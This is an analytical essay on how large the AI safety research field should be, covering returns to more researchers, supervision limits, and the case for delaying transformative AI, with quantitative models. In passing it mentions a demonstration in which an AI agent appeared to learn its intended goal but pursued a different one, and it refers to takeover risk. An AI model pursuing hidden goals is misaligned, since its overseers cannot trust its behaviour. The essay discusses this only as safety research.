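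John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and heard that many technically strong candidates for policy work do not know which government agencies exist or how a policy gets made. They learn this mainly by working in government. Fellowship places are few; GovAI's three-month fellowships had a record intake of 74, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

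Teichman's interviews also show that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors, so organisations with money to spare still hire mainly people who need little supervision. If one senior researcher could supervise four newcomers, 2,000 newcomers would need 500 supervisors, but the 2025 headcount included only about 600 technical staff across all levels of experience. Training more juniors may therefore increase competition for jobs without adding much research.

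Kairos and Constellation accept much of this. They see smaller returns from additional researchers, especially outside the top 10%, and think the field already has more good ideas than people who can get governments and companies to adopt them. They therefore argue for expanding the field by training different kinds of people. They have an interest in this conclusion, since the article that argued for it also advertised their new residency for generalists, which took 27 people in summer 2026. But others have moved in the same direction. MATS, for example, has added a track for founders and field-builders.

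### What happened in other fields

In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) studied several past attempts by philanthropists to build new fields. He did the work for what is now Coefficient Giving, partly to guide its grants on AI risk, and concluded that the obvious methods, such as fellowships, conferences, courses and research centres, often work.

His most thorough case is bioethics. American doctors had long handled medical ethics themselves, but showed little interest in the questions raised by heart transplants and research scandals in the 1960s. Philosophers and theologians took them up, with perhaps $10–20 million from philanthropists and other funders through the 1970s. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, founded in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. When government commissions and courts needed experts, there were bioethicists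 ready to advise them. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

The law professor Henry Manne had similar success with law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions. He ran seminars for law professors and judges, and 40% of federal judges had attended one by 1990. He also organised fellowships that helped economics students take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic jobs.

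Field-building went badly in two of Muehlhauser's cases, cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology. Advocates appealed to the public before they had done much science, and disparaged researchers in neighbouring fields, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser isn't sure how much this mattered, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central ideas were doubtful.

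These histories show that a modest amount of money can help create an influential field, but not how often it does. Muehlhauser chose cases that resembled AI risk research and had good sources, and fields that failed are less likely to have historians. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders, but also that they got lucky. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had much less influence. AI companies employ their own safety researchers and write their own safety policies, so they have not left the kind of gap that American doctors did.

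The successes are also weak evidence for training people in very large numbers. Manne's fellowships produced 33 people, and his seminars taught judges and professors who already had influence. Influence also doesn't prove that a field did good, and people still dispute whether bioethics improved medicine. It took about 15 years to get from the first bioethics centre to required courses in most American medical schools, while BlueDot wants its 100,000 people by 2030.

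## The case that a few researchers and ideas matter more than numbers

Some people who take the danger from AI very seriously think adding more researchers is the wrong goal. They expect most progress on safety to come from a few researchers and ideas, in which case thousands of extra people might barely change the risk.

The argument starts from the claim that research output is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people account for most of the total. A post on the EA Forum explains this by saying that the ingredients of good research multiply. Someone 50% better than average at each of five things, such as judgement, drive and choosing collaborators, would produce 7.6 times as much as an average researcher (1.5⁵), while someone half as good as average at each would produce about 3% as much as the average researcher. Early success also brings better colleagues and more resources, so part of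 the gap between the best researchers and the rest comes from luck and timing.

In a hypothetical field of 100 researchers, one person produces 100 units of useful work, nine produce 10 each and ninety produce 1 each, for a total of 280. The field would lose 36% of its output if the best researcher left, but only 16% if half of the ninety did. A newcomer with no idea of their own ability should still expect to contribute 2.8 units, the average, even though the typical researcher contributes only 1. Recruiting at random is therefore still worthwhile in a heavy-tailed field, but far less valuable than recruiting the right person.

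The evidence that a few researchers and ideas matter more than numbers in AI safety consists mostly of researchers' opinions of each other's work. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, written when OpenAI had about 400 employees and seven people on its scalable alignment team, argues that OpenAI would have hired more alignment researchers if more great ones had existed. It finds the research itself more troubling, because very little of it seems to get at the core of the problem. In a forum debate about academic research, one participant guessed that the small community deliberately working on catastrophic risk had done about 70% of the useful work, weighted by value. The post they were debating had compared headcounts because they were easier to get, and its writer agreed that value would be a better measure.

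### Easy problems and hard problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks the field has grown in the wrong direction. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because that is where he can see.

He illustrates how this could happen with two imaginary newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't trust the sensors they would use to check. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves into governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides for a judge. He produces some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Over time the field fills up with people like Bob, because tangible results keep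 them working and funded even when nobody can easily tell whether the work makes a catastrophe less likely.

Wentworth also thinks that people flinch from hard problems. A third newcomer, Carol, briefly wonders whether she could solve Alice's problem without relying on the sensors, but she sees no way to begin and turns to something easier. She may later say that the easier version is useful progress, or that future AI systems will handle the hard part. Companies add another bias, because a chief executive who wants to build advanced AI quickly will prefer safety experts whose views allow it.

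His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. He has only an undergraduate degree, and says the skills matter rather than the qualification. He thinks university groups mostly attract fairly typical science and engineering students, who don't yet know enough to see how to start on the hard problems. He has tried training people and now thinks nothing can replace years of technical study. He would also like the new recruits to form a largely separate community, so that they don't pick up the existing field's habits and go back to easier problems.

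Wentworth's essay explains how a field could go wrong, but doesn't show that AI safety has. He takes it as given that most researchers are working on the wrong problems, links to other essays for the argument, and acknowledges that easy problems could be the right ones. A hostile reviewer on the same page objects that Wentworth is wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows and that much of what he calls streetlighting is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. A more favourable reviewer found the essay insightful, but thought people can also do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

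The researcher Leo Gao replied that most work in any field is poor, often predictably so, but a few people do good work anyway. He thought that at least 90% of papers at the NeurIPS conference contribute nothing to the development of highly capable AI, even though that development is advancing alarmingly fast.

Weak work could also do harm by changing what the field rewards. Another commenter, comparing the field to cancer research, argued that once most people in a field are doing useless work, they will develop standards of success that protect it. The commenter expected $100 billion of government money for alignment to attract many projects that were about alignment in name only. Such standards would be a stronger reason to worry about growth than waste alone, because they would make life harder for the few people doing good work.

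Geoffrey Irving, who leads the research organisation Resolution, gives a technical reason to want new ideas. He told Reed (2026) on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the companies' plans for controlling superintelligence might work, but that all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important ways. He expects something to change when models become better than the people supervising them. At Google DeepMind, his team had trained a model called Sparrow to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but when they also trained it to write poetry, it readily wrote horribly racist poems. Its good behaviour had not carried over from answering questions to writing poems, and the step from human-level to superhuman AI could be much larger.

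More experiments on current models may therefore not remove the main uncertainty, however many people run them. Resolution plans to use mathematics and small experiments designed to reproduce the problems that would appear in AI systems above human level. Irving thinks this kind of theory is badly neglected because AI companies have done so well by trial and error. A proof that some approach must fail would also be useful, since companies could then stop relying on that approach.

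### Why ideas still need many hands

Computer vision provides an example of one idea mattering more than a lot of patient work. Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, at first needed far too much computation to use on images, and researchers spent over a year making one such system more efficient. Shortly afterwards, a team at Google Brain had the idea of cutting each picture into patches, which made the approach practical and soon made the earlier efficiency work irrelevant.

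The EA Forum post that tells this story does not conclude that a field needs only a few thinkers. Someone has to notice a problem, define it, find a way to measure it, propose a solution and test it, and each stage can take years. Having more people helps with testing, because a mistake may go unnoticed for a long time if few people look for it. Alfred Kempe's nineteenth-century proof that four colours are enough for any map passed peer review, and it was years before anyone found the flaw. A similar flaw in a safety method could be disastrous if developers already relied on it.

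It is also hard to predict who will have the ideas. Research judgement and creativity take a long time to assess and often show only in someone's track record. If selectors can't recognise an exceptional researcher at 22, they may have to let many people try. A forum post from when the field had only about a hundred researchers argued that one of the next few thousand might be a year away from the crucial insight.

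How many exceptional researchers a larger intake adds depends on who the extra people are. Suppose the field takes in 1,000 people and 1 in 100 is exceptional, giving it ten exceptional people. If it took in 10,000 equally good people, it would get a hundred. But if the most able people had mostly applied already, and only 1 in 1,000 of the additional 9,000 was exceptional, the total would be just 19. At the research programme SPAR, the number of strong applicants grew more slowly than the number of applications, which suggests that the true answer lies between these two. Wentworth would avoid the problem by recruiting people who already have the necessary skills, especially physicists.

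### Too few people to learn from

A large intake of new researchers would also need teachers. Most technical safety organisations were founded in 2021 or later, so few people have had time to become experienced safety researchers. Hiring managers already say they can each supervise only a few juniors.

When research output is heavy-tailed, supervision by the most productive researchers displaces a lot of research. If a senior researcher produces ten times as much as an ordinary one and spends a fifth of their time on four juniors, the field loses two ordinary researcher-years of work for every year of supervision. To make up for that, each year of supervision would have to add half a researcher-year to each junior's output. That seems achievable for a junior who has a long career in the field, but unlikely for one who leaves after a three-month fellowship.

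Universities have many more senior scientists experienced in supervising students, and some participants in the debate about academic research thought they could solve the shortage of supervisors. Others doubted this, because a good machine learning supervisor may have little useful to say about aligning systems more capable than people. Such a supervisor could still teach a student to design an experiment, leaving the scarce safety specialists free to advise on what to study.

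The shortage of supervisors should also ease as earlier recruits gain experience. If 150 people can each train four newcomers a year, and one newcomer in ten can supervise others three years later, each annual cohort adds 60 supervisors. A smaller intake today would mean fewer supervisors in 2029. But three years is a long wait for anyone who expects transformative AI sooner, and the calculation assumes that people trained by overstretched supervisors will supervise well.

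### What one more researcher-year is worth

The usual way to model diminishing returns is to assume that every doubling of effort brings the same benefit. Let Q be all the effort the field has ever put in, measured in researcher-years, and let r be the number of percentage points of risk that each doubling removes. Increasing the total from Q₀ to Q then removes

risk removed = r × log₂(Q / Q₀)

and the next researcher-year removes approximately

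r / (Q × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.69.

If the field had grown by 40% a year to reach 1,100 people in 2025, its members would have put in about 3,850 researcher-years by the end of that year, so 4,000 is a reasonable figure for Q. Nobody knows r. If it were 2 percentage points, one more researcher-year would reduce risk by about 0.0007 points, or seven chances in a million. Once Q reached 8,000, another researcher-year would reduce it by half as much.

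If BlueDot reached its target of 100,000 people, a year of their work starting from Q = 4,000 would add 4.7 doublings and remove 9.4 points of risk. If the field stayed at 2,000 people, a year's work would add 0.58 doublings and remove 1.2 points. Fifty times as many people would therefore achieve about eight times as much. The extra 8 points would still be an enormous benefit, so diminishing returns alone don't rule out the case for a very large field, but multiplying today's benefit by fifty would overstate the gain. Q rises with time as well as headcount, which also gives people who favour delay an argument.

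If returns diminish, dividing a field's total benefit by its number of researchers overstates the value of adding one more. A spreadsheet discussed on the EA Forum used this method to value a career in AI safety. It took an estimated 10% chance that alignment researchers would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, in scenarios where their work mattered, and divided it by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that 500 people would have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the next person would add less than the average. The commenter suggested spreading the benefit over doublings of quality-weighted effort, with each doubling cutting the remaining risk by perhaps 5–10%. For a risk of 20%, that is a cut of 1 to 2 percentage points.

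The author accepted the correction and added a different curve to the spreadsheet, in which each person's contribution shrinks exponentially as the field grows. The user sets how fast it shrinks by estimating how much risk the community would remove at half its size. The table shows how much this matters when 1,000 people would remove 10 points of risk and 500 would have removed 8.

| Method | Risk removed by one more person |
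| --- | --- |
| Total divided by headcount | 0.010 points |
| Same benefit from every doubling | 0.0029 points |
| Exponentially shrinking contributions | 0.0018 points |

Dividing by headcount overstates the next person's value by a factor of three to six here. The two corrected figures differ, although both fit the same guess about the effect of halving the field, and nobody has data that would show which curve is right.

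Another commenter doubted that any smooth curve could describe the problem. Making AI safe might take a whole organisation of brilliant researchers rather than just one, in which case returns would rise with numbers for a while before they fell. In the extreme version, a threshold model, effort achieves very little until a solution is complete, and then removes a great deal of risk at once.

When the threshold's location is uncertain, the threshold model can give the same expected returns as the logarithmic one. Suppose a complete solution would remove 20 points of risk and take between 4,000 and 4 million researcher-years in total, a range of ten doublings. If the threshold is equally likely to lie in any of the ten, each doubling has a 10% chance of removing 20 points. The expected reduction is 2 points per doubling, the same as in the logarithmic model with r = 2. Someone who believes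 in a threshold but has no idea where it lies should therefore value the next researcher as highly as someone who believes in steady diminishing returns.

The models produce different results once people know something about the threshold. If a solution would certainly take 20,000 researcher-years and transformative AI will arrive when the field has put in 10,000, another thousand would achieve nothing. If it will arrive at 19,500, the same thousand would remove the full 20 points. People who are confident that the field is far from a solution should therefore value recruitment less than the logarithmic model implies, and value delaying transformative AI more.

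Counting only the effort spent on the core problems captures Wentworth's view better. If 5% of the work so far had gone into them, Q would be 200 rather than 4,000. With r still at 2 points, the next researcher-year on these problems would remove 0.014 points of risk, twenty times the earlier figure, while a year spent on anything else would remove nothing. Persuading an able researcher to switch to these problems would then be worth as much as finding a new one, and could be much quicker.

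### Evidence from older sciences

Economists have measured falling returns to research in other areas. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers. They found that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years now took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research productivity halved roughly every 13 years.

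These results support diminishing returns, but they don't support keeping a field small. Chips kept improving at the same rate only because companies kept adding researchers. Safety researchers may face a similar task, since they have to keep up with rapidly improving AI systems. But the size of the decline is weak evidence about a field where most of the work is only a few years old. Early discoveries may still be easy to make, and a new idea could open up a line of research where progress is easy again. AI safety also has no equivalent of a transistor count, so nobody can do the same calculation for it.

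A large field may also become worse at recognising new ideas. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, comparing years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many. They expected overloaded readers to fall back on work they already knew, and new ideas to crowd each other out before any could gain a following.

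| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers that disrupt earlier work more than they build on it | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5% overall | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |

Roughly, a paper scores highly on the disruption measure if later papers cite it without also citing the older work it drew on. Chu and Evans found a similar pattern in attention. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000.

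Size is probably only part of the explanation, because fields usually get older as they get bigger. In their *Supplementary Information*, Chu and Evans adjust for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects, and find that a tenfold rise in papers increases the correlation between successive rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of a field's ageing. A hundredfold rise would add 0.18, just over a third of the difference between 0.25 and 0.74 in the table. Chu and Evans also say they can't rule out that a fruitful set of early papers both attracts researchers and stays at the top.

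AI safety is still near the small end of their range. Silva's count of safety papers roughly doubled in 2025, to just under 1,300. If it kept doubling every year, it would pass 10,000 in 2028. But safety researchers also read and publish in machine learning, which is already enormous, so they may face the problems of a large field before their own becomes one. However, a lot of safety work appears in company reports and forum posts, where citations are a poor guide to influence. A stable list of leading papers would also do no harm if those papers were right.

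The study counts papers rather than people, so it gives no reason to turn away recruits who would go into policy or engineering jobs and publish nothing. Chu and Evans suggest that universities reward fewer, more original papers and that leading journals give more space to unfamiliar ideas, but they don't recommend having fewer researchers. Fellowships could similarly put less weight on whether fellows finish a paper in three months, which would also help people like Wentworth's Alice.

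### Where the next researcher should work

Irving told Reed that many of the safety researchers at AI companies should leave and join governments or non-profits, because so many already work at the companies that one more adds less there than they would elsewhere. He thinks people overlook this because they see themselves as the only person pursuing a particular project. If they thought of themselves as safety researchers with broad knowledge, they would see that the company could partly make up for their absence and that a government could use their advice on many subjects. He added that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

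Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute gave him access to national security experts and policymakers that he hadn't had at the companies. It could also present its own results to other governments, along with work by independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research, and be taken much more seriously than those groups would have been on their own.

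The logarithmic model shows when his argument holds. If company teams had put in 1,000 researcher-years and government teams 100, and a doubling of either removed the same amount of risk, the next researcher-year would be worth ten times as much in government. If a doubling at the companies removed twice as much risk, it would still be worth five times as much in government. A doubling at the companies would have to remove ten times as much risk before it made sense for a researcher to stay. Some company researchers may be that effective, because they can study models before release and persuade their colleagues to adopt a safeguard. This is less likely for researchers whose projects an outside group could do just as well.

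Irving's case also depends on whether the company replaces the person who leaves. If it hires someone nearly as good, the move does very little harm. If it closes the position, the company may lose a safety advocate whom no outsider can replace. Irving has a stake in this because he co-founded a non-profit that is hiring, and the interview page carries its job advertisement. But he has worked both inside and outside companies, and his claim is modest and covers only the next few people to move.

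The same reasoning applies to research topics. If newcomers all choose the same few, returns on those topics will fall faster than the size of the whole field would suggest. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected projects and mentors' research streams from the public lists of four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each by theme. Garg, who had been applying for research jobs in the field, treats each project as a bet on what the next researchers should learn.

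Project lists are a good place to look for crowding, because fellows usually choose from what mentors offer. Mentors tend to offer what they already work on, and some of their fellows later become mentors, so a shortage of supervisors can also narrow the range of topics. But project lists don't show what fellows do after the programme. Counting streams without adjusting for the number of places also gives a stream with eight fellows the same weight as a stream with one.

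Most of the papers in Silva's count fall under interpretability, red-teaming or alignment training, which is some evidence of crowding. These categories are broad, though, and two interpretability papers may have almost nothing in common. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. A count by topic would not show that change, but it would matter to a newcomer who had spent two years learning the older approach.

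Participants in the forum debate about academic research pointed out that when two methods do the same job, such as two ways of supervising a powerful AI system, researchers can safely crowd into one and neglect the other. But the field can't neglect either one when it needs both. A model with the right goals could still fail badly in unfamiliar conditions, and a very reliable model could pursue the wrong goals. Another thousand people working on only one of those problems would not reduce the danger from the other.

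## The case for more time, and how delay would enlarge the field

Safety researchers can do more before transformative AI arrives if there are more of them or if its arrival is delayed. A one-year delay would give everyone in the field another year to work, including the few exceptional researchers who are hard to identify in advance.

In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez concluded from this that 40–60% of alignment researchers should work on delaying dangerous AI, up from the roughly 20% they thought were doing so. They also wanted 20–40% of field-builders to work on delay, up from about 10%. A few months earlier, they had urged almost every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment.

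Much of what they called "buying time" was still research. They believed the arrival date of advanced AI depended largely on how worried people at the leading companies were and whether those people had practical steps to take. They therefore wanted more experiments that made abstract dangers concrete, such as one in which an AI agent appeared to learn the intended goal but had learned a different one. They also backed the evaluations project that later became METR, hoping that a test showing dangerous behaviour would persuade a company to hold a model back. Their follow-up, *Ways to buy time*, adds talks at AI companies, joint retreats and agreements not to publish advances in capabilities. They thought one or two very good teams could run all the events the field needed, whereas five or more could usefully look for failures in existing models.

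The argument is strongest for researchers of ordinary ability. Larsen and colleagues found it plausible that the best researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. In the hypothetical field described earlier, 100 researchers produce 280 units of work a year, and most produce 1 unit each. One of those researchers could match a year of their own research by delaying dangerous AI for 31 hours, the time the whole field takes to produce 1 unit.

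Moving people out of research means less research gets done, and how much is lost depends on how much researchers differ in productivity. Larsen and colleagues thought that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and wanted that share to fall to about 50%. Suppose AI was ten years away and the field stayed the same size. If all researchers were equally productive, the change would have to delay AI by six years to make up for the lost research. If the people who switched had been producing only 5% of the field's output, a delay of about six months would be enough.

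Larsen and colleagues estimated that an hour spent buying time would yield 1.5 to 5 hours of quality-adjusted research. They were still revising the calculation and had not published it, so readers could not check its assumptions.

### The hundred-to-one objection

Wasil posted the same essay on the EA Forum as *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (Akash, 2022). Linch, a commenter, objected that there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to make AI more capable. Linch thought buying time would therefore be 100 times less efficient than safety research on average, so it would suit only people 100 times better at it.

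Another commenter, Emrik, replied that the number of people working on capabilities affects both options equally, so it cancels out. An average member of a field of 300 does 1/300 of its work, and so breaks even by delaying AI by 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours, for every year spent trying.

If 30,000 people contribute equally to AI progress, each of them moves it forward by about 18 minutes a year. Delaying AI by 29 hours would therefore take cancelling out a year's work by 100 people. Persuading one engineer to change careers can't do that, but designing a test that holds up a whole company's release might. Buying time is a good choice for people who can influence decisions of that size, but a poor one for most others.

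Linch also expected more resistance to delay than to safety research, because companies would gladly adopt a cheap safety method that engineers could install like other software, while asking them to stop building AI threatens the plans and livelihoods of everyone involved. Emrik thought this was a fair point, but that a larger industry also offered more people to persuade and made industry-wide rules more valuable. A third commenter, Max Clarke, guessed that only about 3,000 people were really advancing capabilities and only 30 were advancing alignment. The other 270 alignment researchers would then have about 11 people each to influence, which he thought wasn't hopeless.

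Some people thought a large campaign for delay would do harm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, warned that telling people how powerful AI will be often makes them want to help build it. He also expected campaigners to be tempted to exaggerate, and thought a community that spent most of its time on advocacy would soon lose its ability to think clearly. He still considered buying time one of the best uses of his own time, but the idea of 10,000 people attempting it frightened him. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit suggested that anyone the essay persuaded to switch was probably a bad fit for the work.

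Larsen and colleagues accepted that clumsy outreach could backfire, and recommended outreach only for people with good judgement and a strong grasp of the technical arguments. They thought experiments that demonstrate a danger were less risky because these need little more than technical skill. Larsen thought the strongest objection was that slowing OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic could let a less careful company overtake them. In 2022 Larsen and colleagues believed these companies were more than six months ahead of such rivals, which left some room to slow down but not much.

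### How much larger the field would become

The first version of the 2025 headcount listed 620 technical FTEs, and the curve fitted to it rose by 21% a year. The table projects that growth forward.

| Years after 2025 | Technical staff | Researcher-years of work since 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 620 | 0 |
| 2 | 910 | 1,510 |
| 4 | 1,330 | 3,720 |

If transformative AI were due after two years but arrived two years late, the work done from 2025 onwards would rise from 1,510 to 3,720 researcher-years. To do that much work without a delay, the field would need an average of 1,860 technical staff over the first two years instead of 755. A two-year delay would therefore add as many hours of work as immediately making the field about two and a half times as large.

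The gain looks smaller beside everything the field has already done. If returns follow the logarithmic model, what counts is how many times the total effort doubles. For a field that has always grown at the same rate, the answer is simple:

doublings added = years of delay × log₂(1 + growth rate)

If the field grows 21% a year, a two-year delay adds 0.55 of a doubling. If each doubling removed 2 percentage points of risk, the illustrative figure used earlier, the delay would remove 1.1 points. At 40% a year, the highest growth estimate given earlier, two years would add 0.97 of a doubling and remove 1.9 points.

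The formula also gives the same answer no matter when the delay happens. If the pause comes ten years later, far more people can use the extra time, but they are adding to a much larger stock of past work, and the two effects cancel out. Larsen and colleagues listed the size of the field as one reason to want extra time at the end, but that reason doesn't hold if returns are logarithmic and growth is steady.

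### If recruitment slows down too

These projections assume that the field's growth depends only on how much time passes, but some of it probably follows advances in AI, as it seems to have done after ChatGPT's release. If a pause meant two years without striking new models, fewer people might join and some might leave.

The next table shows what would happen if a two-year delay began in 2027, when the field would have 910 technical staff and about 4,760 researcher-years of past work.

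| Growth during the delay | Technical staff at the end | Researcher-years added | Doublings added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% a year | 1,330 | 2,210 | 0.55 |
| 10% a year | 1,100 | 2,000 | 0.51 |
| None | 910 | 1,820 | 0.47 |
| Shrinking 10% a year | 735 | 1,640 | 0.43 |

Even if the field stopped growing, it would gain about 85% as many doublings as with normal growth. Most of the benefit comes from giving existing researchers more time, so the case for delay doesn't depend much on whether recruitment keeps up. This also weakens the argument for delay as a way to enlarge the field, because growth over two years adds less than a tenth of a doubling.

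Delay does proportionally more for people who are still in training. If transformative AI is two years away, a recruit who needs six months to become useful will do 18 months of useful work before it arrives. A two-year delay would raise that to 42 months. Someone who needs three years of training would go from contributing nothing to contributing a year of work. Longer delays would also ease the shortage of mentors, because recruits would have time to become supervisors.

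Delay would also give more time to the AI companies, which are growing faster than the safety field. How much this matters depends on what the delay stops. A ban on training larger models might slow the companies' hiring, but postponing one product would leave most of their work unaffected. More people would also have something to lose from the next delay, which makes Linch's objection stronger over time.

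Funding might suffer too, because a long slowdown could make donors' shares in AI companies worth far less.

### Extra time at the end

Larsen and colleagues had other reasons to prefer a late delay. Near the end, researchers would know how the dangerous systems work and could experiment on them directly. They would also have AI assistants, which might make a year of research worth 5 to 10 times as much as one in 2022.

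These reasons matter most if earlier work turns out to be of little use on the final systems. Suppose only research on nearly finished systems counts, and the field would normally have six months for it. A two-year delay at that point would make the useful time five times as long, which is 2.3 doublings even if nobody joined the field. That is about four times the benefit of the same delay when all past work counts equally.

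How much a delay helps researchers depends partly on when it happens. A test that stops a company just before it releases a dangerous model adds time at the end, when researchers can study the final systems. Persuading companies to publish less, or capabilities researchers to change jobs, slows progress years earlier, before those systems exist. Some opponents of an early pause expect alignment research to stall without better models and return to speculation.

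An early delay has advantages of its own, because ideas take time to spread. Emrik pointed out that a useful but difficult idea reaches only a few people at first, and each person who learns it makes others more likely to learn it too. A method discovered in 2026 could help everyone who works on the problem from then on, but the same method might reach almost nobody if it were discovered a month before time ran out.

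Some research also has to be done in sequence. If a method needs six experiments, each lasting four months and depending on the result of the last, it will take two years however many people the field employs. If the method is needed within a year, more staff won't get it finished in time, but a long enough delay will, whether it comes early or late. This is the part of the argument that recruiters find hardest to answer.

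### Planning for an early or a late arrival

Nobody in AI safety controls when advanced AI will arrive, so most people have to decide which date to plan for. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much good a person's efforts would do if AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

More time allows resources to compound. Funders can invest their money, and researchers can train more researchers and use earlier results to decide what to study next. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. At those rates, the community's resources would be two to six times as large after eight years. After eighteen years they would be 5.6 to 55 times as large, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Forethought adds that the movement could fizzle out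 or drift away from its aims.

Each person or dollar might also achieve less if AI arrives late. Forethought expects the risk would already be lower, because governments and other donors would have had longer to act. The safety community might have less influence too. Many of its members now work at or alongside the leading companies, but by 2045 the most advanced projects could be in China or under government control.

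Forethought therefore advises people differently depending on what they can offer. Researchers and policy specialists who already know the field well should concentrate on the next few years, when skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should plan for a date closer to 2035. It would be very hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because building new organisations and training new researchers takes time. Later, funders may also be able to pay for large numbers of AI workers.

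Part of the advice depends on how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover. Two Forethought researchers separately estimated that such a future would be worth 29% and 54% more with a 2035 arrival than with a 2027 one, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a tiny group to seize power. By these estimates, reducing takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as reducing it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world. The researchers say they could easily have ranked the dates differently on another day, so these figures deserve very little weight.

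The probability of each date also matters. A funder who thinks arrival in 2027 is three times as likely as in 2035 could reasonably spend quickly, even if each dollar would do more good in 2035.

Forethought's comparison is also weaker evidence for deliberate delay than it may seem. In its 2035 and 2045 worlds, AI arrives later partly because improvements are harder to find, which also makes the final stages slower and easier to manage. A pause wouldn't make improvements harder to find, and if companies kept buying chips and refining their methods during it, progress afterwards could be faster than without a pause.

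### Bostrom's short, late pause

Waiting also means that more people die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, a harm that safety researchers seldom count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) weighs this harm against the benefits of safer AI. He considers only the interests of people alive today and assumes that a successful superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400.

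Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If launching now would carry a risk of p, and safety work removes a share g each year, then after t years:

risk at launch = p × (1 − g)ᵗ

If the initial risk p is 20% and the risk falls by a proportion g of 10% each year, it is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk makes up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. The table gives the best waiting times from his basic model.

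| Risk if launched now | Progress of 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 6.8 months |
| 20% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and safety progress is steady but slow. If progress is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

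The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With 20% risk and 10% progress, discounting the future by 3% a year lengthens the best wait from 8 months to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch immediately. If we further assume that extra years matter less to people who already have many, the best wait returns to about a year.

The death rate matters even more. Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, based on an average of 40 remaining years of life. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because most people alive now will die decades from now. Using a rate of 1% in his basic formula lengthens the wait from eight months to more than eight years.

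Bostrom's formula has no term for the number of researchers, so a field of 100,000 would make no difference unless it changed g, the fixed annual rate at which risk falls. A fixed rate suits a steadily growing field. At 21% growth, total effort increases by about 0.28 of a doubling a year. If each doubling removed 10% of the remaining risk, the top of the range that an EA Forum commenter suggested, the risk would fall by 2.9% a year. To reach Bostrom's "moderate" rate of 10%, each doubling would have to remove about a third of the remaining risk. In his basic model, with a starting risk of 20%, it is better to wait if g is 10% and to launch immediately if g is 2.9%. On his assumptions, a more productive safety field strengthens the case for waiting.

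A more detailed version of the model separates the years before superintelligence is possible from any pause once a company could launch it. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up when researchers can finally study the real system, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. In one scenario, risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the following year, and 5% a year for the next five. A starting risk of 20% would drop to about 14% after 3.6 months and 10.5% after 1.3 years. Five more years would only bring it to about 8%. The best pause in this scenario lasts 1.3 years.

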